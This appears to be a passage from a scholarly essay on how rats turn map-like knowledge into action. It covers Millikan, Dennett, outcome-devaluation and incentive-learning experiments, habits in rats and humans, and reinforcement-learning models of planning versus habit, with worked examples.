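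Latent learning is therefore good evidence against the idea that each piece of a map must have guided the relevant act before it can represent anything, but not against Ramsey's looser idea that maps belong to animals that steer by them. Ramsey's idea, however, doesn't explain how a rat steers by a map it has never used for that purpose, a question Tolman also left unanswered.

### The hen's food call

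Millikan thinks that simple animals never face the problem of getting from a description to an act. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come and eat. The call describes the situation, because it does its job only if there is food where she is. It also directs the chicks, because its job is to bring them to her. Millikan assumes that the call sets a chick running directly, without the chick forming a belief that there is food over there, calling up a desire to eat, and working out that it should go. She named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

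She thinks the call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. Separate descriptions and goals are useless to an animal unless it can combine them through practical inference. So she expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, when a state that both described facts and set goals split into two specialised ones.

Even a map can both describe the world and direct action. Millikan mentions evidence that a honeybee has an inner map, and that another bee's dance leads it to mark the position of nectar on it. If the bee uses such a mark only to fly to the marked place, the mark both represents where the nectar is and directs the bee there. Guthrie's objection does not apply to such a bee, even though it has a map in Tolman's sense.

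The rat at the T-junction can't have a map that simple. Its map marks both food and water, and the rat goes to one, the other or neither, depending on its state. It can also store the layout of a maze that contains nothing it wants. Millikan considers storing information with no immediate use a more advanced ability, and latent learning is a clear case of it. In her account, the rat does have a gap between knowledge and action, but the gap is an advantage because it lets the animal use the same knowledge for many different acts.

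Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's wider theory doesn't allow the split. A description gets its content partly from helping some mechanism to act, so there must be a range of acts it is supposed to lead to. We could then say that it directs the animal to perform one of them, which would make every representation a pushmi-pullyu. Even if Artiga is right, this would not help Tolman, because a state that directs the rat to "go left, or go right, or stay here, depending" doesn't determine which of these the rat should do.

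Ward (2026) would set a stricter standard, on which a state is directive only if it helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions vary, and only if it isn't tied to any particular behaviour. The string in Guthrie's experiment triggered one practised movement, so by this standard nothing in his account of the rat represents a goal. A rat that gets to the food by whatever path is open is a much better candidate for having a state that does.

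Millikan suggests that human intentions also both describe and direct. If I intend to go left, the same state can direct my legs and represent, for the rest of my planning, that I am about to be on the left, so the brain doesn't have to store this twice. This fits Bratman's view that people plan around what they already intend. An intention would then produce movement without a further step, but the rat still has to form an intention from its separate beliefs and desires. Millikan calls this step practical inference but doesn't describe how it works.

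### Trying out acts in the head

Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, had already suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism may carry a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions in its head and carry out the best. By a model he meant a physical system that works in the same way as the thing it models. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines several regular motions to give the height of the tide.

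However accurate a tide predictor is, a harbour master still has to read the result and decide when a ship should sail. If the brain's model also needs someone to read it and pick the best action, Craik has turned Tolman's map into a working model without explaining how it leads the rat to act.

Daniel Dennett described the same idea in the 1990s as a stage in the evolution of minds. A Skinnerian creature, as he called it, tries different acts and repeats the ones that bring rewards, which works well unless an early mistake kills it. A Popperian creature first tries its acts on an inner model. Dennett named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

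The Skinnerian creature gets its scores from outside, through food on its tongue or a thorn in its paw, and nobody supposes that something inside it must also judge the food to be good. The Popperian creature gets no food from an imagined turn, so something inside it has to supply the score. Dennett suggested in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that the body helps supply it. The thought of stepping off a high ledge can bring on vertigo, and the thought of eating something rotten can bring on nausea. These reactions are crude and sometimes out of date, but they are better than chance, and they don't require the creature to reason first that the act is a bad idea.

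A rat could choose at the T-junction in much the same way. Its brain begins to activate a left turn but holds back the movement. Millikan cites the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who found evidence that imagining a movement uses some of the same brain areas as making it, and suggested that inhibition keeps the imagined movement from reaching the muscles. The model then produces the state it has learned to associate with the end of the left arm, where there is food. That state excites part of the system that real food excites, and hunger strengthens that excitement. If the excitement is strong enough, the inhibition lifts and the rat turns left. Otherwise, the brain tests the right turn in the same way.

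No part of this sequence has to understand the maze. The scorer only has to react to predicted food somewhat as it reacts to real food, and that reaction lets the movement go ahead. This is also why the tortoise's argument doesn't apply. If the score worked by telling the rat that going left would be good, it would add another sentence to the notebook, but it works by removing a brake on the movement. Dennett's general strategy for avoiding a regress is to divide a clever agent into less clever parts, and to keep dividing until the parts are simple enough for a machine. This sequence applies that strategy to the choice, as STRIPS had applied it to the search.

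The scorer resembles an internal version of Hull and Spence's anticipatory chewing, but because it gets its input from a model, it can react to food at the end of a route the rat has never taken. The reaction to an imagined meal also has to be incomplete. If it reduced hunger as a real meal does, imagining food could end the rat's hunger before it left the fork.

Some findings suggest that brains contain parts of this kind. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008, *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*) describe recordings from rats' place cells, each of which normally fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Before a rat chose between two routes, its place cells fired in an order that followed one route and then the other. They also report that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, reflect the current values of expected outcomes. Neither finding shows that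 a score given to an imagined route caused the rat to take it.

A scorer that works without understanding could still be built in more than one way. It might keep a fixed score for food, learned when the rat was hungry, so that a rat that has just eaten its fill still goes to the left arm. Or it might react afresh to the predicted food each time, so that the same rat stays where it is. Both designs use the same map and stop the regress, so we can't use arguments about regresses to determine which one a rat has.

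## Experiments that separate knowing from wanting, 1981 to 2026

A hungry rat that has always found food on the left will turn left again, whether it uses a map or repeats a habit. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make the goal unappealing after training, away from the maze, and then see which way the rat goes. When Tolman tried this in 1933, he gave rats electric shocks in the compartment where they used to eat and put them back at the start, and they ran straight into the compartment. This was awkward for a theory of expectations, although Neal Miller at Yale soon got rats to hold back in a similar experiment. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at the University of Cambridge used a better method, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. They made the food itself unappealing.

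### Spoiling the food after training

Adams and Dickinson's experiment had three stages:

1. **Training.** Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food. A second kind also arrived from time to time, whatever they did.
2. **Devaluation.** With no lever to press, some of the rats ate the food they had worked for and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill for a while. The others had the injection after eating the second food. After several such pairings, each rat avoided the food that had preceded its illness.
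3. **Test.** The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

The last stage matters because the rats got no food in it. If the spoiled food had kept arriving, a rat could have learned that pressing now brought something nasty, and Thorndike could have explained the drop as punishment. Without the food, his theory predicts no drop, because reward had strengthened the connection between lever and pressing during training, and an illness days later, away from the lever, should not change that connection. The second food rules out simpler explanations, because both groups had been equally ill and both had come to dislike something they used to eat in that box.

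The rats must therefore have remembered what pressing produced, and their changed attitude toward it must have affected their pressing. A rat that remembered only that the lever brought pellets would have pressed as before, and a rat that disliked the pellets but did not remember what produced them would have had no reason to avoid the lever in particular. Spence and Lippitt had separated knowing from wanting by changing the rats' needs, whereas Adams and Dickinson kept the rats hungry and changed the value of one food.

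They did not get the rats to stop completely, however. Some pressing remained, and Dickinson later suggested that this remainder was habit.

### Criteria for belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this reasoning into a definition in 1990. They asked when an animal's behavior can be explained by its beliefs and desires, as Hume's followers explain human behavior, and proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action. The animal must act because it knows that the act produces the result (the belief criterion) and because it wants that result now (the desire criterion). Devaluation tests the desire criterion. Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion by changing whether the act produces the result, so that the experimenter can see whether the animal adjusts.

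Some purposeful-looking behaviour fails the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment in which a bowl of food moved away twice as fast as a chick walked towards it, and followed at twice the chick's speed when it walked away. A chick that understood the effect of its walking could have got the food by retreating, but the chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl. This is a problem for maze experiments, because a rat that runs to food may just be approaching places it associates with eating. Lever pressing is better evidence, since L. J. Hammond showed in 1980 that thirsty rats press much less once water is as likely to come when they don't press as when they do.

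"Belief" and "desire" are strong words for what these tests measure. Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, argues that a system made only of associations, which excite or inhibit one another, can produce behaviour that looks rational without making inferences. Guthrie's question of what makes the rat press the lever applies whether the rat believes that the lever brings pellets or merely associates the two.

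### A rat has to learn what hunger does to food

Bernard Balleine, who worked with Dickinson at Cambridge, found that a change in hunger often makes no difference to what a rat does. In an experiment he reported in 1992, he trained rats to press a lever for a new kind of food while they were full. He then made some of them hungry and tested them without food. The hungry rats knew that the lever brought food and they needed food, but they pressed no faster than rats that were still full. Only those that had eaten the new food while hungry before the test pressed faster. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

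Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, obtained the same pattern with thirst. They gave 28 rats a flavoured sweet drink in a separate cage, half when thirsty and half when not. All the rats then learned, while not thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. For the test, they withheld water from half of each group for most of a day, and pressing the lever did not produce the drink.

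| State when the rat tasted the drink | State at the test | Pressing at the test |
|---|---|---|
| not thirsty | not thirsty | low |
| thirsty | not thirsty | low |
| not thirsty | thirsty | low |
| thirsty | thirsty | high |

When presses produced the drink again, all the thirsty rats pressed fast, including those that had never tasted it while thirsty. So thirst did make the drink more rewarding to them, but they hadn't known that it would. In another experiment, each rat had two levers for different drinks and had tasted only one of the drinks while thirsty. Once thirsty, it favoured the lever for that drink, a preference that a general burst of energy from thirst cannot explain.

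Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning, and illness seems to work the same way. After a single pairing of sugar with illness, their rats kept pressing for sugar until they had tasted it again and found it disgusting. Adams and Dickinson's rats had several pairings, so they had chances to taste the food again after first becoming ill.

This is a problem for MacCorquodale and Meehl's expectancy-times-value rule, in which value is current need times attachment. Suppose a rat has an expectancy of 0.8 that pressing brings the drink and an attachment of 2 to it, and that its need is 1 when it has had plenty of water and 5 when it is thirsty. Its tendency to press should rise from 1.6 (0.8 × 1 × 2) to 8 (0.8 × 5 × 2) when it becomes thirsty. The rats in the third row of the table behaved as though their tendency had stayed at 1.6.

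The multiplication can survive, but not this definition of value. Value has to be something the rat remembers about a particular result in a particular state:

tendency to act = expectancy × V(result, state)

A rat learns V for "this drink when thirsty" by drinking it when thirsty. Until then, it uses the value it learned in some other state. To predict which way a rat will turn, a psychologist therefore sometimes needs to know what it has eaten before and in what state, as well as whether it knows the maze and is hungry. Spence and Lippitt could ignore this because their rats had presumably eaten when hungry and drunk when thirsty all their lives.

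Tolman deserves some credit for proposing in 1949 that needs become attached to particular goals through experience. He called such an attachment a "cathexis". In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine noted the resemblance to incentive learning.

### The lever and the flap

In some of Balleine's experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but rarely pushed the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but pushed the flap often. The change in hunger affected flap-pushing at once, but it affected lever-pressing only after the rats had tasted the food in their new state.

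Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether the distance from the food was responsible. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or do the reverse, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats were injected with lithium, which causes illness, straight after their one session with sugar. Another eight were injected six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second act less than the others did, but the first act just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again. Those rats performed the first act less than the rest did, but tasting the sugar again did not further change how often they performed the second.

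The result may also settle a disagreement with Robert Rescorla, who had found that a single bout of illness made rats less willing to perform an act, even if they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his apparatus had no flap to push, so pressing the lever was nearly the last thing his rats did before eating. Dickinson and Balleine attribute the effect on acts this close to the food to Pavlovian conditioning, in which sights and sounds that accompany a food come to excite the animal directly, depending on its present needs.

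This direct effect can be dramatic. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes how Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge squirted horribly salty water into rats' mouths whenever a small stick came out of the wall. The rats learned to keep away from the stick. The researchers then injected chemicals that produce a craving for salt, which these rats had never felt. When the stick next came out, the rats rushed over and gnawed it. The same essay retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that night from too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

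MacCorquodale and Meehl's original rule therefore seems to fit the last step before the food, where present need acts directly, better than the earlier steps. The Sicilian story, though only one anecdote, also suggests a limit to Dennett's suggestion that we judge imagined acts by how our bodies react to them. A reaction from Dickinson's stomach would have guided him correctly, but the mere idea of watermelon did not produce one. A rat at a fork far from its food may likewise have only a remembered value to guide it.

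### Linking the act and its result

Devaluation experiments show that rats know which result belongs to which act. They don't show how rats use that knowledge. In 2009, Sanne de Wit and Dickinson compared two theories that differ in the direction of the association. In outcome-response theory, the sight of the box reminds the rat of pellets, and the thought of pellets triggers pressing because pellets and pressing have gone together. In response-outcome theory, the rat thinks of pressing, which reminds it of pellets, and it then evaluates the pellets.

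Guthrie's objection that the rat is left buried in thought hardly applies to the outcome-response theory, because the theory's chain of associations ends in a movement. But the chain doesn't include wanting. A rat that has learned to loathe the pellets may still think of them when it sees the box, and that thought should make it press the lever. Unwanted food might come to mind less readily, but then we would have to explain how the food's value has that effect.

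Response-outcome theory includes wanting but still doesn't explain how thought leads to action, which was Guthrie's objection to Tolman. A rat could think of pressing the lever, think of the pellets and judge them delicious, yet stay where it is, like Blackburn's tortoise.

Both kinds of link probably exist. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe an experiment in which rats earned two foods in strict alternation, for example pellets for pressing a lever, then sugar for pulling a chain, then pellets again. The experimenters withheld both foods until the rats gave up, and then presented one free pellet. The rats pulled the chain, which they had usually done after a pellet, rather than pressing the lever, as they would have if the pellet had reminded them how to get pellets. Making pellets less attractive did not weaken this effect. In a related experiment,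 one food served as the cue for an act that earned a different food. When the experimenters devalued the earned food, the rats still selected the act but performed it less vigorously. The cue food had brought the act to mind, and the value of the earned food affected whether the rats carried it out.

Dickinson and Balleine's associative-cybernetic model combines the two. ("Cybernetic" refers to feedback.) For a rat in front of a lever, it works like this:

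1. The sight of the lever excites pressing through an ordinary stimulus-response connection, but too weakly to produce a press.
2. The same excitation activates the rat's representation of pressing, which retrieves its usual result, the pellets.
3. The pellets activate whatever value the rat has learned for them in its present state.
4. A good value sends excitation back to the motor system, and a bad value sends inhibition.
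5. This feedback adds to the excitation from step 1. If the total passes a threshold, the rat presses.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the sight of the lever supplies 0.6. If the rat likes the pellets, they might add 0.7, for a total of 1.3, and it presses. If the pellets once made it ill, they might subtract 0.5, leaving 0.1, and it doesn't press. The feedback goes to the whole motor system and doesn't have to specify an act, because only pressing is already partly excited and so only pressing crosses the threshold.

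This answers the regress question, because nothing in the rat has to read the value and decide what to do about it. Stimulus-response theory also supplies part of the answer. A connection of the kind Guthrie described suggests the act and provides part of the impulse to perform it, while knowledge of the kind Tolman described allows or blocks that impulse. The model is weaker at explaining new routes, which were meant to be the strength of Tolman's map. Some stimulus has to suggest an act before the rat can evaluate it, and the rat in the example looks only one act ahead, so the example doesn't show how it would find a new route through several forks.

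The third step has some independent support. Delamater describes experiments by Peter Holland's group in which a tone preceded sugar and the experimenters then made the sugar disgusting to the rats. When the tone sounded, rats that had heard few pairings licked plain water as though it were the spoiled sugar, and made faces of dislike. After 112 pairings this reaction had largely gone, but the rats still approached the food cup less than rats whose sugar was unspoiled, so they expected sugar and took its new value into account. The value of an expected food can apparently affect a rat's behaviour without the rat experiencing something close to its taste.

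### When stimulus-response theory is right

In an experiment published in 1982, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others 500, then paired the pellets with illness. The rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less in the test, as in 1981. The rats with 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness, although they would no longer eat the pellets. In these rats, a stimulus seems to have triggered the movement whether or not they wanted its result. Psychologists now call this a habit. For a well-practised act, then, Hull's theory described the rat better than Tolman's did.

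Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because the rat loses track of the relation between its pressing and the food, not because of the number of presses itself. A highly trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it seldom experiences what happens when it presses more or less. He predicted that habits would form quickly if pressing faster hardly increased the amount of food, and they do. Rats that earn a pellet for the first press after some interval become insensitive to devaluation sooner than rats that earn one for a certain number of presses.

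The distinction also applies in mazes. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (2018) compares rats that go to the place where food was with rats that repeat the turn that led to it. Experimenters tell the two apart by starting the rat from the opposite side, where the old turn leads to the wrong arm. Rats that had already eaten their fill of the reward were more likely to repeat the turn. Unlike repeating the turn, then, going to the place depended on wanting the food. The old question of whether rats learn places or turns therefore had no single answer, even for one maze.

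Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation after training that would normally produce a habit. Damage to the inner part has roughly the opposite effect.

Habits form in the laboratory only under narrow conditions. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that habits do not emerge when animals learn two acts for two different rewards. The type of reward also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that worked for sugar became insensitive to devaluation, while rats that worked for grain pellets under the same procedure did not, though each group had only five rats.

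### The missing human habits

People have habits, so psychologists expected overtraining to produce them in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that it did. Their volunteers pressed buttons for snacks. Those trained for three days kept pressing for a snack even after they had eaten their fill of it, while those trained for one day did not.

De Wit and colleagues tried to build on this and reported five failures in 2018. Extra training did not make responding more habitual in two versions of a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, in a task where they collected rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. A later study that Watson and colleagues discuss may partly explain these failures. About a third of its participants responded less for a devalued food, while the rest responded about equally for that food and one that had not been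 devalued. On average, the sample looked goal-directed. People who scored high on worry and discontent became insensitive to the devaluation sooner.

The problem may lie as much in the definition of a habit as in the training. Experimenters usually infer a habit when devaluation makes no difference, but Balleine and Dezfouli point out that devaluation may also make no difference to someone who is confused or forgetful, or who fails to combine what they know with what they want. Another possible explanation is incentive learning. A rat that has not tasted its food since becoming full presses as though from habit, but it may know exactly what the lever brings and be using an out-of-date value for the food. Small experiments add to the problem because they often miss real differences.

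Balleine and Dezfouli prefer to look for positive signs of habit, such as speed, and for sequences of movements that run as a unit. Watson and colleagues give the example of someone who sets out to drive to work by way of the dry cleaner's but drives straight to work. The driver began with a goal, then carried out the familiar sequence instead. On this account, goals and habits usually cooperate, much as a plan of the kind Miller, Galanter and Pribram described can trigger a well-practised routine.

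Recent experiments have made the standard tests look less dependable. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the contingency test, which corresponds to Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, also failed to reveal habits in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found a problem with the devaluation test, which corresponds to the other criterion. If the devaluation is too weak, people who still want the outcome keep working for it, and researchers mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. This mistake is especially likely in human experiments that devalue an outcome by telling participants it no longer counts, rather than by making them ill.

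Time pressure seemed like it might avoid these problems, since a habit should be ready before a person has had time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had some success with this approach in 2019, when they trained people for days to press a certain key for each symbol and then swapped some of the keys. People who had to respond very quickly often pressed the old key, but with a little more time they pressed the new one.

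*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compares this kind of test with outcome devaluation and finds that their results conflict. In the devaluation task, participants learned responses that led to different outcomes, such as seeing people or visiting landscapes, and then heard that one outcome was no longer valuable. If habit caused their mistakes, they should have made the old response most often when they had the least time. Instead, they made it more often with about a second to prepare than with less than half a second, even after the researchers excluded two people who had followed the instructions backwards. With so little time, some people may not have managed any trained response. But if a stimulus triggered the old response directly, it is hard to explain why people made it more often when they had more time to think.

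## Computing a choice from a map, and the search for that process in the brain

Dickinson and Balleine's model evaluates one act at a time, but a rat in a maze may have to pass several forks to reach its food. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn to choose the actions that bring the most reward, has a general method for making such a series of choices. Johnson (2008) argues in a neuroscience doctoral thesis, *On the use of cognitive maps*, that this method answers the old criticisms of cognitive maps. The method specifies the computations that lead from a stimulus to an action, even though nobody can observe them in the animal's behaviour.

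### A maze with two forks in a row

Reinforcement learning divides the problem into a few parts:

- **State.** The situation the rat is in, such as standing at a certain fork.
- **Transition model.** The probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. This is the map, and MacCorquodale and Meehl's S1-R1-S2 units have nearly the same form.
- **Reward.** A number for how good or bad it is to reach a state. It can depend on hunger and thirst.
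- **Value.** The total reward that the rat can expect from now on.
- **Policy.** A rule that assigns an action to each state.

In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to calculate values without adding up every possible future separately. The value of an action depends only on what the rat gets next and on the value of the state it then finds itself in:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

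Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and R is the reward for getting there. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′, or 0 if the run ends there. The Σ means that we add the results for every state that might come next.

Suppose a left turn at the first fork leads to a west fork, and a right turn leads to an east fork. At the west fork, the left arm is empty and the right arm has a dish that holds food eight times in ten. At the east fork, the left arm has water and the right arm has a crumb. A hungry rat values a full dish at 10, the crumb at 4 and the water at 1. A thirsty rat values the water at 10, a full dish at 1 and the crumb at 0. Each stretch of path subtracts 1 for effort.

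1. Roll the model forward. From the first fork, it produces two second forks and then four arms.
2. Add up the rewards at the far end. For the hungry rat, the arm with the dish is worth 0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 7.
3. Take the maximum at each second fork. The hungry rat's best turn at the west fork is worth 7, so being at the west fork is worth 7.
4. Back these values up to the first fork, subtract the effort of getting to the second one, and take the maximum again.

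| Turn | Hungry rat | Thirsty rat |
|---|---|---|
| West fork, left (empty) | −1 | −1 |
| West fork, right (dish) | 7 | −0.2 |
| East fork, left (water) | 0 | 9 |
| East fork, right (crumb) | 3 | −1 |
| First fork, left | −1 + 7 = 6 | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |
| First fork, right | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

Using the same transition model, the hungry rat should go left and then right, and the thirsty rat right and then left. MacCorquodale and Meehl's multiplication is the last step of this calculation. They did not describe how one meal could change the value of a turn several forks earlier, but Bellman's equation does.

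The equation stops the regress, as the sowbug and Hull's formula do, because a circuit can take a maximum by having the stronger of two signals suppress the weaker one. The equation can also use a map, which the other two cannot. It is a candidate mechanism only if something in the rat carries out steps like those in the equation.

To predict real behaviour, theorists usually replace the maximum with a rule that makes the best action the most likely. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how strictly the animal follows its values. The hungry rat turns left 98 per cent of the time when β is 1, but only 73 per cent when β is 0.25. A psychologist can estimate β from some of an animal's choices and test the estimate on the rest.

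The calculation grows so quickly that an animal that worked out every consequence before moving really would be buried in thought. With two paths at every fork, two forks give four routes, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. If routes rejoin, the rat can save work by valuing each place once, however many routes lead to it. But a state may include more than the rat's location. If it also matters which of twenty dishes are full, each place in the maze becomes more than a million states. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* points out that building and evaluating a tree of possible choices and outcomes soon makes unrealistic demands on working memory.

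### Cheaper ways to get a value

The planning calculation is called model-based, because it uses the transition model at the moment of choice. A model-free learner has no transition model. It stores a single number for each action in each state and corrects the number after each experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of next state − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got or now expects and what it had expected. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the error the animal corrects at once.

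Suppose α is 0.5 and a hungry rat starts with every value at 0. On its first two runs it goes left and then right, and the dish is full. After the first run, the right turn at the west fork has a value of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. But the left turn at the first fork has a value of −0.5, because when the rat made that turn it had only spent effort to reach a fork that was still worth nothing. On the second run the west fork is worth 4.5, and the value of the first left turn rises to 1.5. The value of food moves back one fork per run, so in Tolman and Honzik's maze it would need fourteen runs to reach the first fork, which is far too slow to explain the late-fed rats. (Some versions keep a fading trace of recent turns, which spreads value faster.)

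The stored number also contains no information about what the reward was. A rat that learned a value of 6 for the left turn while hungry still has that value when it is thirsty, so it goes left. Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat, behaved similarly. There is good evidence that the brain uses prediction errors of this kind. Bursts of activity in cells that release the chemical dopamine seem to track the error, and as an animal learns, the bursts shift from the reward to the stimulus that predicts it.

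The computer scientist Richard Sutton combined the two methods around 1990 in a design called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a transition model and stores values. Between real actions, it uses the model to generate imagined steps, such as "right at the west fork leads to food", and applies the model-free correction to them as if they had happened. When it has to choose, it only looks up the stored values. In a small grid maze that Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in their textbook, an agent without imagined steps took about 25 runs to find an efficient route, while one with 50 imagined steps after each real one took about three.

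A rat that worked like this could do its planning in its home cage. After finding food in Tolman and Honzik's maze, it could go back over the fourteen forks in its head, starting with the last, and have good values for all of them before its next run. At the fork, it would behave almost like Guthrie's rat, since the sight of the place would call up a turn without any search. This makes the devaluation experiments harder to interpret, because a rat that presses less for a spoiled food may think of the food when it sees the lever, or it may have lowered the value of pressing some time between the illness and the test. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment with separate learning and performance phases, in which people's choices suggested that model-based thinking in an earlier phase had trained the model-free values they used later.

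In 1993, Peter Dayan, a theoretical neuroscientist, proposed a compromise called the successor representation. For each state or action, the animal stores how often it can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits usually counting for less. It can then compute a value without searching, by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the current reward there and adding the results.

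Suppose the rat has explored the two-fork maze at random. Half of its left turns at the first fork have led to the empty arm and half to the dish. If we leave out effort, which is the same for every route, the left turn is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 to a hungry rat and the right turn is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, so the rat goes left. When it becomes thirsty, the same stored visits give 0.4 for left and 5 for right, so it changes direction at once without searching.

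But the stored visits are averages over the rat's past behaviour. If the rat used to take the empty arm nine times in ten after turning left, the left turn is worth only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the hungry rat goes right for a crumb. A full search would have found that it could turn left and then choose the dish. The successor representation adjusts well when the rewards change but badly when the paths do, since the old visits no longer apply. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed routes. They still handled changed routes better than a pure successor representation would allow.

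### Arbitrating between planning and habit

If a brain has both a planner and a store of values, the two will sometimes lead to different turns. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain uses whichever system's estimate is more certain. They associated the planner mainly with the prefrontal cortex and the stored values with the outer part of the dorsal striatum, where damage prevents habits from forming.

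In their model, each system keeps a best guess of every action's value and a range of possible values, which is wider when the system is less certain. The planner learns more from each experience, because one new fact about a place in the maze immediately affects the value of every turn that leads there. But each step of its search adds some error because it is approximate. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but the animal can look them up without adding error. For each action, the model uses the best guess from the system with the narrower range, even if the other guess is higher, and then chooses among the actions with the e^(βQ) rule.

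Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training the planner's estimates were more certain, so spoiling the food reduced pressing. Later the stored value of pressing became more certain, and spoiling the food no longer reduced it. The planner still controlled going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food and takes less search. It also still controlled pressing when two acts earned two different foods, because the simulated rat had less experience of each. These results match the general pattern in real rats, though the researchers did not try to fit exact numbers.

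The model also explains incentive learning differently. Dickinson and Balleine thought that tasting a food in a new state taught the rat the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggested that tasting makes the planner's estimates more certain, so that they guide the rat's choices instead of the stored value. They therefore predicted that a rat whose habit system has been disabled should adjust its choices without tasting the food first, whereas on Dickinson and Balleine's account it should still need the taste.

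Daw and colleagues acknowledged that having two systems creates "an additional choice problem". The arbiter in their model only compares two measures of uncertainty, which avoids the regress that would start again if a third system had to judge which recommendation was wiser.

The proposal saves less work than it seems to. In the simplest version, both systems calculate a value and an uncertainty before the arbiter compares them, so the rat has already done the search by the time it finds that it could have relied on habit. Daw and colleagues mention a refinement in which the animal decides at each stage whether to search one step further or use a stored value, weighing the likely benefit of more searching against the time or energy it would take. The animal would have to do the search to work out this benefit exactly, so, like Bratman and colleagues' override, it needs a rough estimate,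 perhaps based on how uncertain the stored value is.

Some researchers doubt that a separate arbiter is necessary. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) used a single scheme for choosing actions to simulate rats in T-mazes, and the rats moved from deliberation to habit as they learned. There was also little evidence in 2005 for an arbiter in the brain. Daw and colleagues suggested two regions of the frontal cortex, partly because damage to one of them, the infralimbic cortex, makes overtrained rats sensitive again to the value of the food.

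Tests suggest that people mix the two systems rather than simply switching between them. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that in a task with two successive choices, a model that blended both kinds of value explained people's behaviour best. People differed widely in how much they relied on each kind. When they had to do a demanding second task at the same time, they relied mostly on model-free values.

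### Rats that stop and look

Tolman's sowbug could hesitate at a fork without having a map. But Tolman also suggested that when a real rat looks down one path and then the other, it samples the result of each option before it moves. Muenzinger called this looking back and forth vicarious trial and error.

Tolman's rats hesitated and looked back and forth most while they were learning. In his account, as *The hippocampus and exploration* (Johnson, Varberg and colleagues, 2012) describes it, rats hardly hesitate at first, when they choose more or less at random, and they stop hesitating once they choose well nearly every time. This is roughly what one would expect if rats search a map when they know enough to do so but have no reliable habit yet. Rats that hesitate more also tend to learn better.

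Johnson and colleagues present "buried in thought" as Guthrie's criticism of this account of hesitation. Guthrie first made the charge before Tolman published his papers on hesitation in 1938 and 1939, but it applies to them too.

A rat may also hesitate for reasons other than comparing results. It could look from side to side because two turning movements are competing, as the sowbug's did, or because it is gathering more information about the paths. Experiments on the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory of places, help a little in telling these causes apart. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012), rats had to find which location currently held a reward and then keep returning to it. Normal rats hesitated more before they had found the reward than after. Rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately, and during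 the search they hesitated less than normal rats.

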